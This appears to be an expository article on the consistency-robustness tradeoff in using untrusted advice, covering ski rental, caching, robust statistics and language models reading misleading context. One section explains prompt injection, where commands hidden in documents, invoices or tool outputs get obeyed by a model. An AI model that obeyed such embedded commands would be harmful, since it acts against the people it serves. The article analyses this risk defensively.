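# The consistency-robustness tradeoff when models take untrusted advice

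## What it means to use advice one cannot trust

Any method that relies on outside information of uncertain quality faces a tradeoff between consistency, which is how well it does when the information is right, and robustness, which is how well it does when the information is as bad as it can be. Computer scientists popularised the two terms from 2018 on, for algorithms that use machine-learned predictions. The same tradeoff appears in statistics, in economic models of advisers and in language models. A language model often answers better when given a relevant document, but a wrong document can make it fail a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

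### One model and one document

Suppose a language model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly on its own, 95% when given a correct document, and 20% when given a misleading one. The model cannot tell correct documents from misleading ones, so it uses the document with the same probability p in either case and otherwise ignores it. Its accuracy is then (70 + 25p)% when the document is correct and (70 − 50p)% when it is misleading.

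Let q be the share of documents that mislead. Average accuracy is 70 + p(25 − 75q), which rises with p only if q is below one third. The model therefore does best by always following the documents when fewer than one in three misleads, and by always ignoring them when more do. If q is known, no intermediate p beats both extremes. If q is unknown, an intermediate p is a hedge. At p = 0.5, the model scores 82.5% with correct documents and 45% with misleading ones. Raising p increases the first score and lowers the second by twice as much.

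The break-even share can also be calculated for models that have been tested. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) put 1,000 questions to 23 models with no added context, with a hint towards the right answer and with a hint towards a plausible wrong one. A model's break-even share is its gain from a correct hint divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from a misleading hint. The shares for four of the models are as follows.

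| Model | Accuracy alone | With correct hint | With misleading hint | Break-even share of misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 96.0% | 98.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.3% | 87.3% | 61.5% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 39.5% | 55.9% | 32.3% | 69% |

The two strongest models in the table break even at the lowest share of misleading hints, because they have little left to gain from correct ones. On questions about recent events or private files, which a model can seldom answer without help, the gain would be larger and the break-even share higher.

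### The terms

The document in the example is advice, meaning any input that may help with a task but is not guaranteed to be right. Predictions, worked examples, hints and recommendations are also advice. The baseline is how well the decision maker does when it ignores the advice, here 70%. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) builds a safeguard on the same idea. It treats a model's performance with no context as the safe level and limits how far added context may pull performance below that level.

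In the example, consistency is 70 + 25p, and robustness is 70 − 50p if no document could do more damage than the misleading ones in the test. This condition matters in every experiment because a benchmark contains only the misleading texts its makers thought of. Accuracy on those texts is therefore an upper bound on robustness.

Neither number means much without the other. Sun and colleagues point out that a model that ignores all context looks perfectly resistant to misleading context, but it also gets no benefit from context worth trusting. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer the right answer in misleading cases only, its accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%. The trained model scored 70.9% with no hint, so correct hints now lowered its accuracy.

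The formal definitions come from the theory of online algorithms, which must act before they know the whole input. Theorists score such an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is its cost divided by the cost of the best solution in hindsight, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, in *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020), call an algorithm α-consistent if its ratio tends to α as the prediction error goes to zero, and β-robust if the ratio stays below β however bad the predictions are. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) writes these two quantities as a pair and notes that they are equal for an algorithm that ignores its advice. In the example, that algorithm is the point (70, 70).

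The probability p is a trust parameter, a number that fixes how far a method relies on the advice. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, stress that the designer has to choose it before knowing how wrong the advice is. In ski rental, the standard textbook problem of the field, the parameter sets how long to rent before buying. They also point out that if the loss from following bad advice is unbounded, any method that follows it with a fixed positive probability has no robustness guarantee. The quiz example hides this weakness because accuracy cannot fall below zero. An agent with access to a company's files or bank account has no such limit on the damage it can do.

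Smoothness means that performance falls gradually as the error in the advice grows. If one figure in a document is out of date, a smooth method loses a little accuracy, while a brittle method drops at once to its worst case. A method with good consistency and good robustness can still be brittle, since those measures describe only the two ends of the range of error. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) finds that in some problems a designer has to give up the best available pairs of consistency and robustness to get smoothness.

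Those best pairs form the frontier, the achievable pairs in which neither number can improve without worsening the other. To call a frontier tight, a theorist has to prove that no method can do better. It is not enough to show that the known methods trade one number for the other.

"Consistency" has other meanings in related fields. In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as the sample grows. In work on language models, the word usually refers to agreement among a model's own answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), for example, describes a training method that keeps a model's output steady across varied contexts. A model that never changed its answer would be perfectly consistent in this sense but would gain nothing from a correct document.

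### What a language model receives

A language model receives advice as context, the text that accompanies the question or task. This can include the operator's instructions, retrieved documents, worked examples and the outputs of tools such as a search engine. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses "context" more broadly to mean the entire input sequence, including tool descriptions and the system prompt (the standing instructions that an agent places before every call).

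All of this arrives as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that words such as "should" and "write" get the same embedding in an operator's instruction as in a user's data. The model has to infer from position and surrounding words whether a passage is an instruction or data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between the two. Bad context can therefore contain commands that the model obeys, as well as false statements. This is called prompt injection when the model obeys such a command.

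Worked examples can also mislead a model, even one that is good at learning from them. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 72.3% on a test of learning from examples, compared with 44.9% for the model with 0.6 billion. But the larger model kept to the facts despite misleading context slightly less often, 24.1% of the time compared with 27.6%. The drop is small and comes from one family of models, but robustness did not improve despite the large gain in consistency.

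### Noise, bias and attack

How much protection is possible depends on why the advice is wrong. Wynn and colleagues imagine a model that helps clinicians summarise patient notes. A busy nurse might accidentally label a non-urgent case as urgent, a clinician with a fixed view of a patient might leave out important details, or someone might act maliciously.

The nurse's slip is an example of noise, which makes advice err at random. Combining more pieces of noisy advice improves accuracy. If each document on a yes-or-no question is independently right with probability two thirds, the majority of five documents is right 79% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of documents grows.

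Systematically wrong advice errs in the same direction every time, as the clinician's notes do. If all five documents copy one outdated page, the majority is right only when that page is, and further copies add no information. Knowing the direction of the error helps, and anyone who also knows its size can correct for it, as with a clock that is always ten minutes fast.

An adversary chooses the advice knowing the method, so it can give wrong advice on exactly the questions where the method would follow it. Good advice on past documents therefore doesn't guarantee good advice on the next one. Proofs in this setting usually have to limit the adversary's power. In robust statistics, for instance, the adversary can replace only a fraction ε of the data, which is called contamination. Zhao and colleagues describe a model between noise and attack. Each prediction is independently right with at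 least some fixed probability and otherwise arbitrary, so the adversary chooses what the errors are but not when they occur.

Two misleading contexts can point to the same wrong answer but differ in how often they mislead a model. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 959 multiple-choice questions with two short contexts that point to the same wrong option. One states a true fact about a different year, place or entity, and the other states a falsehood about the right one. Six open-weight models were tested on questions that each could answer unaided. They switched to the wrong option in 29.3% of cases with the true but inapplicable context and 75.4% with the false one. When a correct statement accompanied the misleading one, the rates fell to 0.9% and 21.0%. For one model, OLMo-2-13B, the rates were nearly the same when each context appeared alone (72.8% and 76.7%).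 A search tool that returns last year's figures routinely supplies true but inapplicable context, whereas a forger can choose whatever misleads best. The 20% in the opening example therefore depends on both the model and the source of its documents.

### The same problem under other names

Several fields study this problem, each in its own vocabulary.

| Field | Form of the advice | When it is right | When it is bad | How the field measures the badness |
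|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online algorithms | Prediction | Perfect prediction | Arbitrary prediction | Prediction error |
| Robust statistics | Data sample | Clean data | Contaminated data | Fraction ε of replaced values |
| Economic models of advisers | Recommendation | Aligned adviser | Misaligned adviser | 1 − α, where the alignment probability α is the chance that the adviser reports truthfully |
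| Language models | Context | Helpful context | Harmful or misleading context | Share of misleading documents |

The rows correspond only loosely. An online algorithm may receive a single prediction that is entirely wrong, while a statistician usually assumes that most of the sample is uncorrupted. A theorem from one row therefore needs a new argument before it can be applied to another.

### Leaving the straight line

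The opening example gives a straight line because it assumes the model cannot tell correct documents from misleading ones. Suppose instead that the model has a check that flags 80% of misleading documents and 10% of correct ones, regardless of the question, and that it ignores flagged documents. Consistency is then 92.5% and robustness 60%, whereas random mixing with the same consistency (p = 0.9) has a robustness of only 25%. But if an adversary learns to write misleading documents that the check flags as rarely as correct ones, the check no longer separates the two kinds, and robustness falls back to 25%, on the line.

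Training can supply some of that power. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a balanced mixture of examples with misleading, correct, irrelevant or no context. Its accuracy with misleading hints rose from 62.5% to 80.7%, while its accuracy with correct hints stayed at 98.1%. The original model could not have reached both accuracies by following hints some of the time and ignoring them the rest. However, the hints came from a fixed test set, and nobody rewrote them to defeat the trained model.

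For at least one classic problem, the line is a proven limit. Brüstle, Cohen and Leonardi (2026), in *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction*, study a player who sees offers one at a time, knows in advance how likely each value is, and must accept or refuse each offer immediately. The score is the player's expected payoff as a fraction of the expected value of the best offer. Without advice, the best possible guarantee is 1/2. With forecasts that may be wrong in any way, consistency C and robustness R must satisfy C + R ≤ 1.

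Two offers are enough to prove the bound. The first is worth 1 for certain. The second is worth 1,000 with probability one in a thousand and otherwise nothing, so it is also worth 1 on average. The better of the two is worth nearly 2 on average. Suppose the player takes the first offer with probability a when the second is forecast to be worthless, and waits for the second with probability b when it is forecast to be valuable. The player earns about a + b on average if the forecasts are always right, and about 2 − (a + b) if they are always wrong. These two amounts add up to about 2 whatever the player does. Dividing them by the best achievable average, also about 2, gives the bound in the limit as the prize becomes rarer and larger. A player who follows the forecast with a fixed probability and otherwise ignores it can reach any point on the line from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0) by choosing that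 probability.

The bound loosens when the player knows something about the forecaster. For forecasts that never exceed the true highest offer, Brüstle and colleagues give a method that guarantees 1/2 when the forecast is useless and reaches 3/4 when it is exact. They prove that no method that keeps the 1/2 guarantee can do better than 3/4. If the player also knows that the forecast is at least a fraction k of the true maximum, the best guarantee is 1/(2 − k), which is 2/3 when k is 1/2.

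The first general question is which pairs of consistency and robustness some method can achieve, given the task, the range of advice the source might supply, and what the decision maker knows about the source. The second is what further information would make more pairs achievable.

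## Proved limits for online algorithms with predictions

An online algorithm makes decisions without knowing future inputs, as when a server chooses which files to keep in memory before seeing the next request, or a trader accepts or refuses today's price before seeing tomorrow's. The rules and objectives of these problems are defined exactly, so theorists can prove which pairs of consistency and robustness are achievable, and for a few problems they know the whole frontier.

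Theorists prove these limits by imagining an adversary who knows the algorithm and picks the input that maximizes its competitive ratio. If the algorithm also receives a prediction, the adversary picks that too. The prediction must be true when measuring consistency, but it can be anything when measuring robustness.

### Caching, where the framework began

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, set out the framework for a cache, a small fast memory that holds k items. When a requested item is not in the cache, the system records a miss, fetches the item and evicts another to make room. Someone who knew the future requests would evict the item whose next request is furthest away. Without that knowledge, no deterministic algorithm has a competitive ratio below k, and no randomised one has a ratio below H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows like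 the logarithm of k. For a cache of 100 items, these limits are 100 and about 5.2.

Suppose a predictor estimates when each item in a cache will next be requested. The obvious algorithm, which evicts the item with the latest predicted return, can perform very badly even when few predictions are wrong. Take a cache with two places and three items, a, b and c. The requests are a once, then b and c in alternation 50 times, and this cycle repeats. The predictor makes only two errors in each cycle of 101 requests. The harmful error occurs when a is requested and the predictor estimates that it will return two steps later. Item a then always has the earliest predicted return, so it stays in the cache while b and c keep replacing each other. The algorithm misses 100 times per cycle, while the best schedule misses twice.

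Evicting any item whose predicted request time has passed does not fix the plan. If the predictor places the next request for every popular item slightly too early, the algorithm evicts the items it is about to need.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii instead built the predictions into Marker, an older algorithm with a worst-case guarantee. Marker divides time into phases, marks each item when a request for it arrives, and evicts only unmarked items, chosen at random. The new version evicts the unmarked item with the latest predicted return. It also tracks the chain of evictions that each newly arrived item sets off, and once a chain grows longer than H_k it goes back to choosing at random. The ratio is at most 2 with perfect predictions and at most 4H_k with arbitrary ones. For 100 items the second figure is about 21, compared with about 9 for Marker alone. Between these ends the bound grows with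 the square root of the prediction error. (The 2018 paper uses "robust" for smoothness and "competitive" for what later authors call robustness.)

### Ski rental worked in full

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, used "consistency" and "robustness" in their present sense and applied them to ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, and does not know how many days the season will last. In hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of b and the number of days. A company choosing between renting cloud servers and buying its own machines faces the same problem.

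Without advice, the best deterministic plan is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. With b = 100, this costs at most 199 when 100 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.99. Buying on any other day gives a worse worst-case ratio, because an adversary can end the season on the day the skier buys. Buying on day 50 then costs 149 instead of 50, and buying on day 150 costs 249 instead of 100.

Suppose the skier has a forecast of the season's length. The naive plan is to buy on the first day if the forecast is at least b days, and otherwise never to buy. Its consistency is 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that its cost exceeds the best possible cost by at most the error of the forecast in days, so it is also smooth. But it has no robustness guarantee. A skier who expects 50 days and skis for 10,000 pays 10,000 instead of 100.

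Their remedy is to delay buying after a long forecast and still allow it eventually after a short one. The trust parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, with smaller values meaning more trust. If the forecast is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb. Otherwise, the skier buys on day b/λ. Both days are rounded up where necessary.

If the forecast correctly predicts a short season, the skier rents throughout and pays the minimum. If it correctly predicts a long one, the skier pays λb − 1 in rent and then b for the skis, while the lowest possible cost is b. The ratio of these costs is just under 1 + λ, which is the consistency.

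Suppose the forecast is wrong. After a long forecast, if the season ends before day λb, the skier has only rented, which is the best choice. If the season reaches day λb, the skier pays λb − 1 + b in total, however long it lasts. The ratio is therefore worst when the best cost is smallest, which happens when the season ends on day λb and gives a ratio of (λb − 1 + b)/λb, just under 1 + 1/λ. After a short forecast, the skier starts to overpay once the season passes day b, because the rent keeps adding up while the best cost stays at b. The worst case is a season that reaches day b/λ, when the skier has paid b/λ − 1 in rent and also buys. Dividing the total by b again gives a ratio just under 1 + 1/λ, so this is the robustness.

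With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is long and on day 200 if it is short. When a long forecast is correct, the skier pays 149, against an optimal cost of 100. A wrong long forecast can result in paying 149 against 50, and a wrong short one 299 against 100. Trusting the forecast this much improves the guaranteed ratio from 1.99 to 1.49 when the forecast is right and worsens it to 2.99 when it is wrong. Small errors do less damage. If the forecast is 100 days and the season lasts 90, the ratio is 149/90, or about 1.66.

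The skier can do better by choosing the purchase day at random. Kumar and colleagues draw it from the first λb days after a long forecast and from the first b/λ days after a short one, with each day slightly more likely than the day before. The adversary must fix the length of the season before the draw, so it cannot time the season to end on the day of purchase. After a long forecast, the probabilities make the expected ratio the same whichever of those λb days ends the season.

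| λ | Consistency, fixed day | Robustness, fixed day | Consistency, random day | Robustness, random day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 1.13 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 1.27 | 2.5 |
| 1 (forecast ignored) | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

### Why no algorithm does better

Wei and Zhang (2020) proved in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* that no ski-rental method beats both methods in the table, at least when b is large. Two other groups had already published the deterministic half of the result.

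Suppose skis cost b = 100 and a deterministic algorithm has a consistency of 1.5. Given a forecast of 1,000 days, the algorithm must choose a definite purchase day, t. If the forecast is right, the skier pays t − 1 + 100, while the optimal cost is 100, so a consistency of 1.5 requires t to be at most 51. Now suppose an adversary gives the same forecast but ends the season on day t. The skier still buys that morning, having seen exactly what they would have seen in a 1,000-day season. The skier pays t + 99, while the optimal cost is t. Since t is at most 51, the ratio is at least 150/51, or about 2.94. For a general price b and a consistency of 1 + λ, the same steps give a robustness of at least 1 + (b − 1)/(λb + 1), which approaches 1 + 1/λ as b grows.

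The proof needs only two seasons, one long and one short, that look identical at the moment of purchase but call for opposite decisions. A consistent algorithm must buy early in the long season, so it also buys early in the short one, where that is the wrong decision. No amount of computing power helps, because the information that would distinguish the two seasons does not yet exist.

Randomised algorithms need a different proof, since the adversary no longer knows the purchase day. Wei and Zhang describe an algorithm by its probabilities of buying on day 1, day 2 and so on. The expected cost for any season length is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so consistency becomes one linear inequality and robustness becomes one for each possible length. A pair of consistency and robustness values is achievable exactly when some set of probabilities satisfies all the inequalities. Solving this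 system shows that an algorithm with robustness γ must have a consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)), which the random-day method attains for large b. At a robustness of 3, the best consistency is 1.22 with a random purchase day and 1.5 with a fixed one.

The best competitive ratio for a randomised algorithm without advice is e/(e − 1), about 1.58. The formula implies that a skier who keeps this robustness also gets a consistency of 1.58, so even perfect forecasts do not improve the guarantee. Any guaranteed benefit from advice in ski rental therefore requires accepting a worse worst-case ratio.

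The tradeoff can be much worse in other problems. In a metrical task system, a machine moves between states, incurring a cost for each move and for handling each request in its current state. *Optimal robustness-consistency tradeoffs for learning-augmented metrical task systems* (Christianson, Shen and Wierman, 2023) gives an algorithm whose cost is at most 1 + ε times that of following the advice. Its cost relative to a robust baseline can reach 2 to a power proportional to 1/ε, and the paper proves that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general. Halving ε squares this bound, whereas halving λ in ski rental only about doubles the corresponding bound. Exact tradeoffs are also known for some applied problems. *Chasing Convex Functions with Long-term Constraints* (Lechowicz, Christianson and colleagues, 2024) finds one for a model of shifting computing work to hours with cleaner electricity.

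### Brittleness

An algorithm can achieve an optimal tradeoff between consistency and robustness and still be nearly useless with realistic predictions. In one search problem, a person looks for a target on an endless straight road without knowing its direction or distance. The best deterministic plan without advice is to walk out and back in alternate directions, doubling the distance each time, which keeps the total walk to at most 9 times the distance to the target.

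With a forecast of the target's position, the searcher can arrange the turning points so that one falls exactly there, at distance y from the start. If the forecast is right, the earlier excursions add up to 2y and the last leg is y, so the ratio is 3. The robustness is still 9. But if the target lies one step beyond y, the searcher turns round just short of it after walking 3y, returns to the start, walks 2y the other way and back, and then goes out to the target. The total is 9y, so an error of one step can give the same ratio as the worst possible forecast.

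This search plan is therefore brittle. To make it smooth, *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* proposes adding a random margin to the forecast, so that the searcher walks somewhat past the predicted location. With a margin that averages 50%, the consistency (the expected ratio for a correct forecast) worsens from 3 to at most 4. Each percentage point by which the forecast falls short then adds at most about 0.24 to the expected ratio, and the robustness stays at 9.

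Sometimes a better design removes the brittleness without worsening consistency or robustness. In one-max search, a trader sees prices one at a time, each between 1 and a known maximum θ, and may accept only one. The score is the accepted price as a fraction of the highest price, so higher is better here. With θ = 100, the best deterministic rule without advice accepts the first price of at least 10 and guarantees a tenth of the highest price. When the trader also has a forecast of the highest price, the frontier consists of the pairs of consistency and robustness whose product is 1/θ, such as a consistency of 0.2 with a robustness of 0.05.

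An algorithm from 2021 reaches this pair with an acceptance threshold that depends on the forecast, but the threshold jumps from about 7.4 to 20 when the forecast reaches 20. If the forecast is 20 and the highest price turns out to be 19.99, the trader refuses it and may have to sell at 1, which is 5% of the maximum. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) replaces the jump with a straight line that reaches 20 only at a forecast of 100. The consistency and robustness do not change, but the same trader now accepts any price above about 7.4 and gets at least 37% of the maximum. With these numbers, a 10% forecast error lowers the guarantee only from 20% to 18%.

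In one-way trading, where the trader may sell in portions, no such repair exists. Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that every algorithm on the frontier of this problem is brittle. To do as well as possible when the forecast is right, the trader must sell only as much as robustness requires as prices rise and save the rest for the predicted peak. If prices turn just below that peak, the trader is left with a large unsold stock and only the minimum that robustness guaranteed.

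Even in ski rental, algorithms with the same consistency and robustness can differ in smoothness. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* shows that the smoothest of them does worse on average when the prediction points to the right decision with some fixed probability. Since real predictions are almost never exact, a brittle algorithm's consistency guarantee rarely applies, and its users can rely only on its robustness.

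### Problems where good advice costs little

How much an algorithm must weaken its worst-case guarantee to benefit from predictions depends on the problem. In the road search, the guarantee need not weaken at all. The searcher with a forecast keeps the ratio of 9, the best possible without one, and improves to 3 when the forecast is right.

A bad prediction also does limited harm when looking up an entry in a sorted list. Ordinary binary search checks the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, so a million entries take about 20 checks. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii describe a version that starts at a predicted position and moves outwards in steps of 2, 4, 8 and so on until it has passed the target, then runs a binary search within that range. If the prediction is off by 16 places, this takes about 8 checks. With a useless prediction, it takes about 40, twice the usual number. Every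 check shows which side the target is on, so a bad prediction soon becomes apparent, and none of the checks made before then is irreversible.

Caching is closer to list search than to ski rental, where a deterministic algorithm with a consistency of exactly 1 has unbounded robustness. Zhao and colleagues report a later caching method, Guard, that matches the best schedule when predictions are perfect and has a robustness of 2H_{k−1} + 2 for a cache that holds k items. When k is 100, this is about 12.4, compared with a limit of 5.2 for randomised algorithms without predictions. Guard relies on caching-specific rules that protect certain items within each phase, so it cannot be applied directly to an algorithm for another problem.

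Scheduling shows how the tradeoff between consistency and robustness can vary within a single problem. A processor has to finish several jobs of unknown length, and the goal is to minimize the sum of their finishing times. For two jobs of lengths 1 and L, where L is at least 1, running the shorter job first gives the minimum sum, L + 2, while the reverse order gives 2L + 1. Always following the predicted order therefore gives at most twice the minimum. Sharing the processor equally, the best strategy without predictions, guarantees at most 4/3 of the minimum. Wei and Zhang found the exact tradeoff between these two strategies. With a consistency of 1 + λ, the best possible robustness is 1 + 1/(1 + 6λ), for λ up to 1/3.

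With n jobs, fully trusting the predictions is much more dangerous. If an enormous job is predicted to be short, it can run first and delay all the others, which pushes the ratio towards n. The best tradeoff between full trust and no trust was still unknown in 2020. For 100 jobs and a consistency of 1.1, Wei and Zhang prove only that the robustness must be at least 2.15, and they report that the method of Kumar and colleagues guarantees 12. This gap leaves open whether the loss of robustness is inherent in the problem or comes from the method.

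### Advice that contains more than a suggestion

All the advice so far has been a prediction with no indication of its quality. The lower bounds hold for algorithms that receive only such a prediction, so richer advice may allow better combinations of consistency and robustness.

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studies a controller that chooses an action at each of many steps and has a trustworthy but imperfect baseline policy. Black-box advice names an action. Grey-box advice also includes the adviser's estimate of each action's total future cost, known as its Q-value. With black-box advice, the method mixes the suggested action with the baseline's in a fixed proportion. More weight on the advice worsens robustness, more weight on the baseline worsens consistency, and the loss grows with the range of possible actions. With grey-box advice, the method adjusts how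 closely it follows the advice at every step. Its consistency is then 1, and its robustness is worse than the baseline's own guarantee by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The same method provably cannot achieve both guarantees with black-box advice.

The extra numbers help because the controller can compare an estimate of future cost with the costs that follow, whereas a bare instruction gives it little to check. The result also assumes that the baseline brings the system back after any deviation, so that the effects of a bad action fade with time. This may well hold for a controller that regulates a building's temperature, but it does not hold for an agent that deletes a database.

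Adding a confidence level to a prediction also helps, provided that it is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) applies this to ski rental, with a forecaster that gives the probability v that the season lasts more than b days. If the skier plans to buy on day k, no later than day b, the ratio is at most 1 + k/b in a long season and at most 1 + b/k in a short one. The expected ratio is therefore at most 1 + vk/b + (1 − v)b/k. This bound is smallest at k = b√((1 − v)/v), where it equals 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)).

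When the predicted probability v of a long season is at most 80%, the skier does better with the standard plan of buying on day b, which gives an expected ratio of at most 1 + v. With b = 100, the skier buys around day 33 if v is 90%, for an expected ratio of at most 1.6, and around day 10 if v is 99%, for a ratio of at most 1.2. The bound never exceeds 1.8, and it falls to 1 when the forecaster is certain. No deterministic rule has a better guarantee for every calibrated forecaster.

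A consistency of 1 with a ratio of at most 1.8 does not violate the lower bound, because 1.8 is an average over the skiers to whom the forecaster assigns a given probability. The tradeoff returns if an adversary can choose the individual skier. Shen and colleagues can also hedge against this. If the skier allows for stated probabilities that are wrong by up to 10 percentage points, the ratio never exceeds about 4.3, but the bound on the expected ratio after a forecast made with certainty rises from 1 to about 1.86. Calibration helps much less when someone picks the cases in which the forecast will fail than when an honest forecaster has limited skill.

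How a prediction expresses confidence also affects its usefulness. A conformal predictor gives a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. When the skier has little information about the season, that range becomes too wide to guide a decision. For a yes-or-no question, it usually includes both answers. A calibrated probability of 70% still gives the skier some information in that case.

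### What carries over to language models

These guarantees require a known cost function, a fallback with its own guarantee, and a measurable error, which free text seldom provides. Every ski season has a price, but the harm done by a misleading paragraph in a legal memo has no agreed unit. Buying on day b costs at most twice the minimum in every season, while a model's answer without context has only an average accuracy measured on past questions, so a design that falls back on that answer has the same uncertainty. The error in a forecast can be measured in days, but one wrong digit in a document may be harmless or disastrous depending on the digit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that free text has no standard measure of error, and that no guarantee of this kind applies to it until someone defines the task, the error and the loss.

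Part of the theory still applies when a language model only supplies the forecast. Suppose a model reads weather reports and emails and outputs a single number, the expected length of the season. The skier's robustness bound of 1 + 1/λ then holds for any output, because the proof allows any forecast. An attacker who controls every email can raise the skier's cost to at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimal cost. This guarantee requires that the model affect the decision only through its forecast, so it no longer holds if the model can also spend money directly.

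Improvements that depend on calibrated confidence are harder to transfer to language models. Zhao and colleagues note that the probability a model assigns to its own words is not necessarily a calibrated probability that its answer is correct, and that agreement among sampled answers does not measure correctness either. They also discuss work on data streams in which the theorems assume an oracle that recognises frequently occurring items. The experiments in that work use ChatGPT and Gemini as the oracle, but nobody has proved that either model meets the theorems' condition on every stream.

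Agents add a further difficulty because they chain many steps. If a search step returns the wrong file, a later step may process that file perfectly and still produce a useless result. Zhao and colleagues show that the ratios of the individual steps do not determine the ratio of the whole chain. That ratio also depends on how much an early mistake can worsen the best result still possible later.

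The argument behind the lower bounds needs far fewer assumptions. If a true document and an indistinguishable forgery call for different actions, a model with no other evidence will do badly in at least one of the two cases. How badly depends on the action, as in the classical problems. When a coding agent tries a suggested fix in a sandbox and runs reliable tests, bad advice wastes a few steps, as in the list search. An agent that sends a payment because of instructions in an invoice is like the skier who has just bought skis, and cannot correct the mistake later.

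## Proved limits for estimates from partly corrupted data

A statistician usually has many observations, most of them sound, but does not know which ones are bad. The standard model of this situation dates from 1964, when the statistician Peter Huber supposed that data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. P is the distribution under study, such as a bell curve around the value to estimate, and Q can be any distribution. The contamination ε is the probability that an observation comes from Q.

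### One bad value among ten

Suppose ten web pages give the population of a town, in thousands, as 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. The mean and the median are both 10. If the first page gives 1,000 instead of 9.6, the mean rises to 109 and the median to 10.05. An attacker who replaces the four lowest values with 1,000 raises the median only to 10.35. A fifth replacement makes one of the two middle values 1,000, and the median becomes 505.

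Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) describes two measures of this resistance. One is the breakdown point, the largest share of observations that an adversary can replace without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean. For the median, it is 40% with ten values and approaches 50% as the sample grows. No estimator that shifts along with the data has a higher breakdown point than the median.

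The influence function measures the effect of a very small contamination. It is the change in the estimate when a share t of the data is moved to a point x, divided by t, as t shrinks to zero. For the mean, it is the distance from x to the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is 1.25 for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below, so a page that gives 1,000 shifts the median no more than one that gives 11. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that an estimator with a bounded influence function has a bounded approximate bias under slight contamination.

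The influence function can also predict the effect of larger contamination. At 10% contamination (ε = 0.1), it predicts that the median moves by at most 0.125 standard deviations, and the exact maximum is 0.14. Loh reproduces a textbook rule of thumb that such predictions are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point, which is 12.5% contamination for the median.

### The error that more data cannot remove

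Sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. If observations have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 100 clean ones is typically off by 0.1, and the mean of 10,000 by 0.01. Contamination adds an error that stays the same however large the sample is.

For the median, the worst Q puts all its values far to one side. The median b of the mixture then satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. The worst bias is b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), which is 0.14 at 10% contamination, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

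Loh proves that no estimator that shifts along with the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. A closely related construction extends this to every estimator. It starts with two bell curves, one centred at 0 and the other at 0.28, which is twice the median's worst bias at ε = 0.1. Taking the higher of the two curves at each point and multiplying it by 0.9 gives a curve with area exactly 1, so it is a valid distribution. This curve never falls below 90% of either bell curve, so it could be either one with 10% contamination. Because the data look the same whether the true centre is 0 or 0.28, any estimate is off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases, even with unlimited data. The lower bound for ski rental has the same structure.

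In Huber's model, the bad observations arrive at random. An adversary who sees the whole sample can do more harm by choosing which observations to replace. If this adversary replaces the lowest tenth with very high values, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the clean distribution, 0.25 above the centre. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives a lower bound for this setting. With n observations, no estimator can guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error below a constant times ε + √(log(1/δ)/n). The median achieves this order of error, and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

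### The price on clean data

A robust estimator is less precise on clean data. Statisticians measure this by efficiency, the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of the robust one. For normal data with variance 1, the best estimator is the mean, which has a variance of 1/n. The median's variance is about 1.57/n, so its efficiency is 64%, and it needs about 157 clean observations to be as precise as the mean is with 100.

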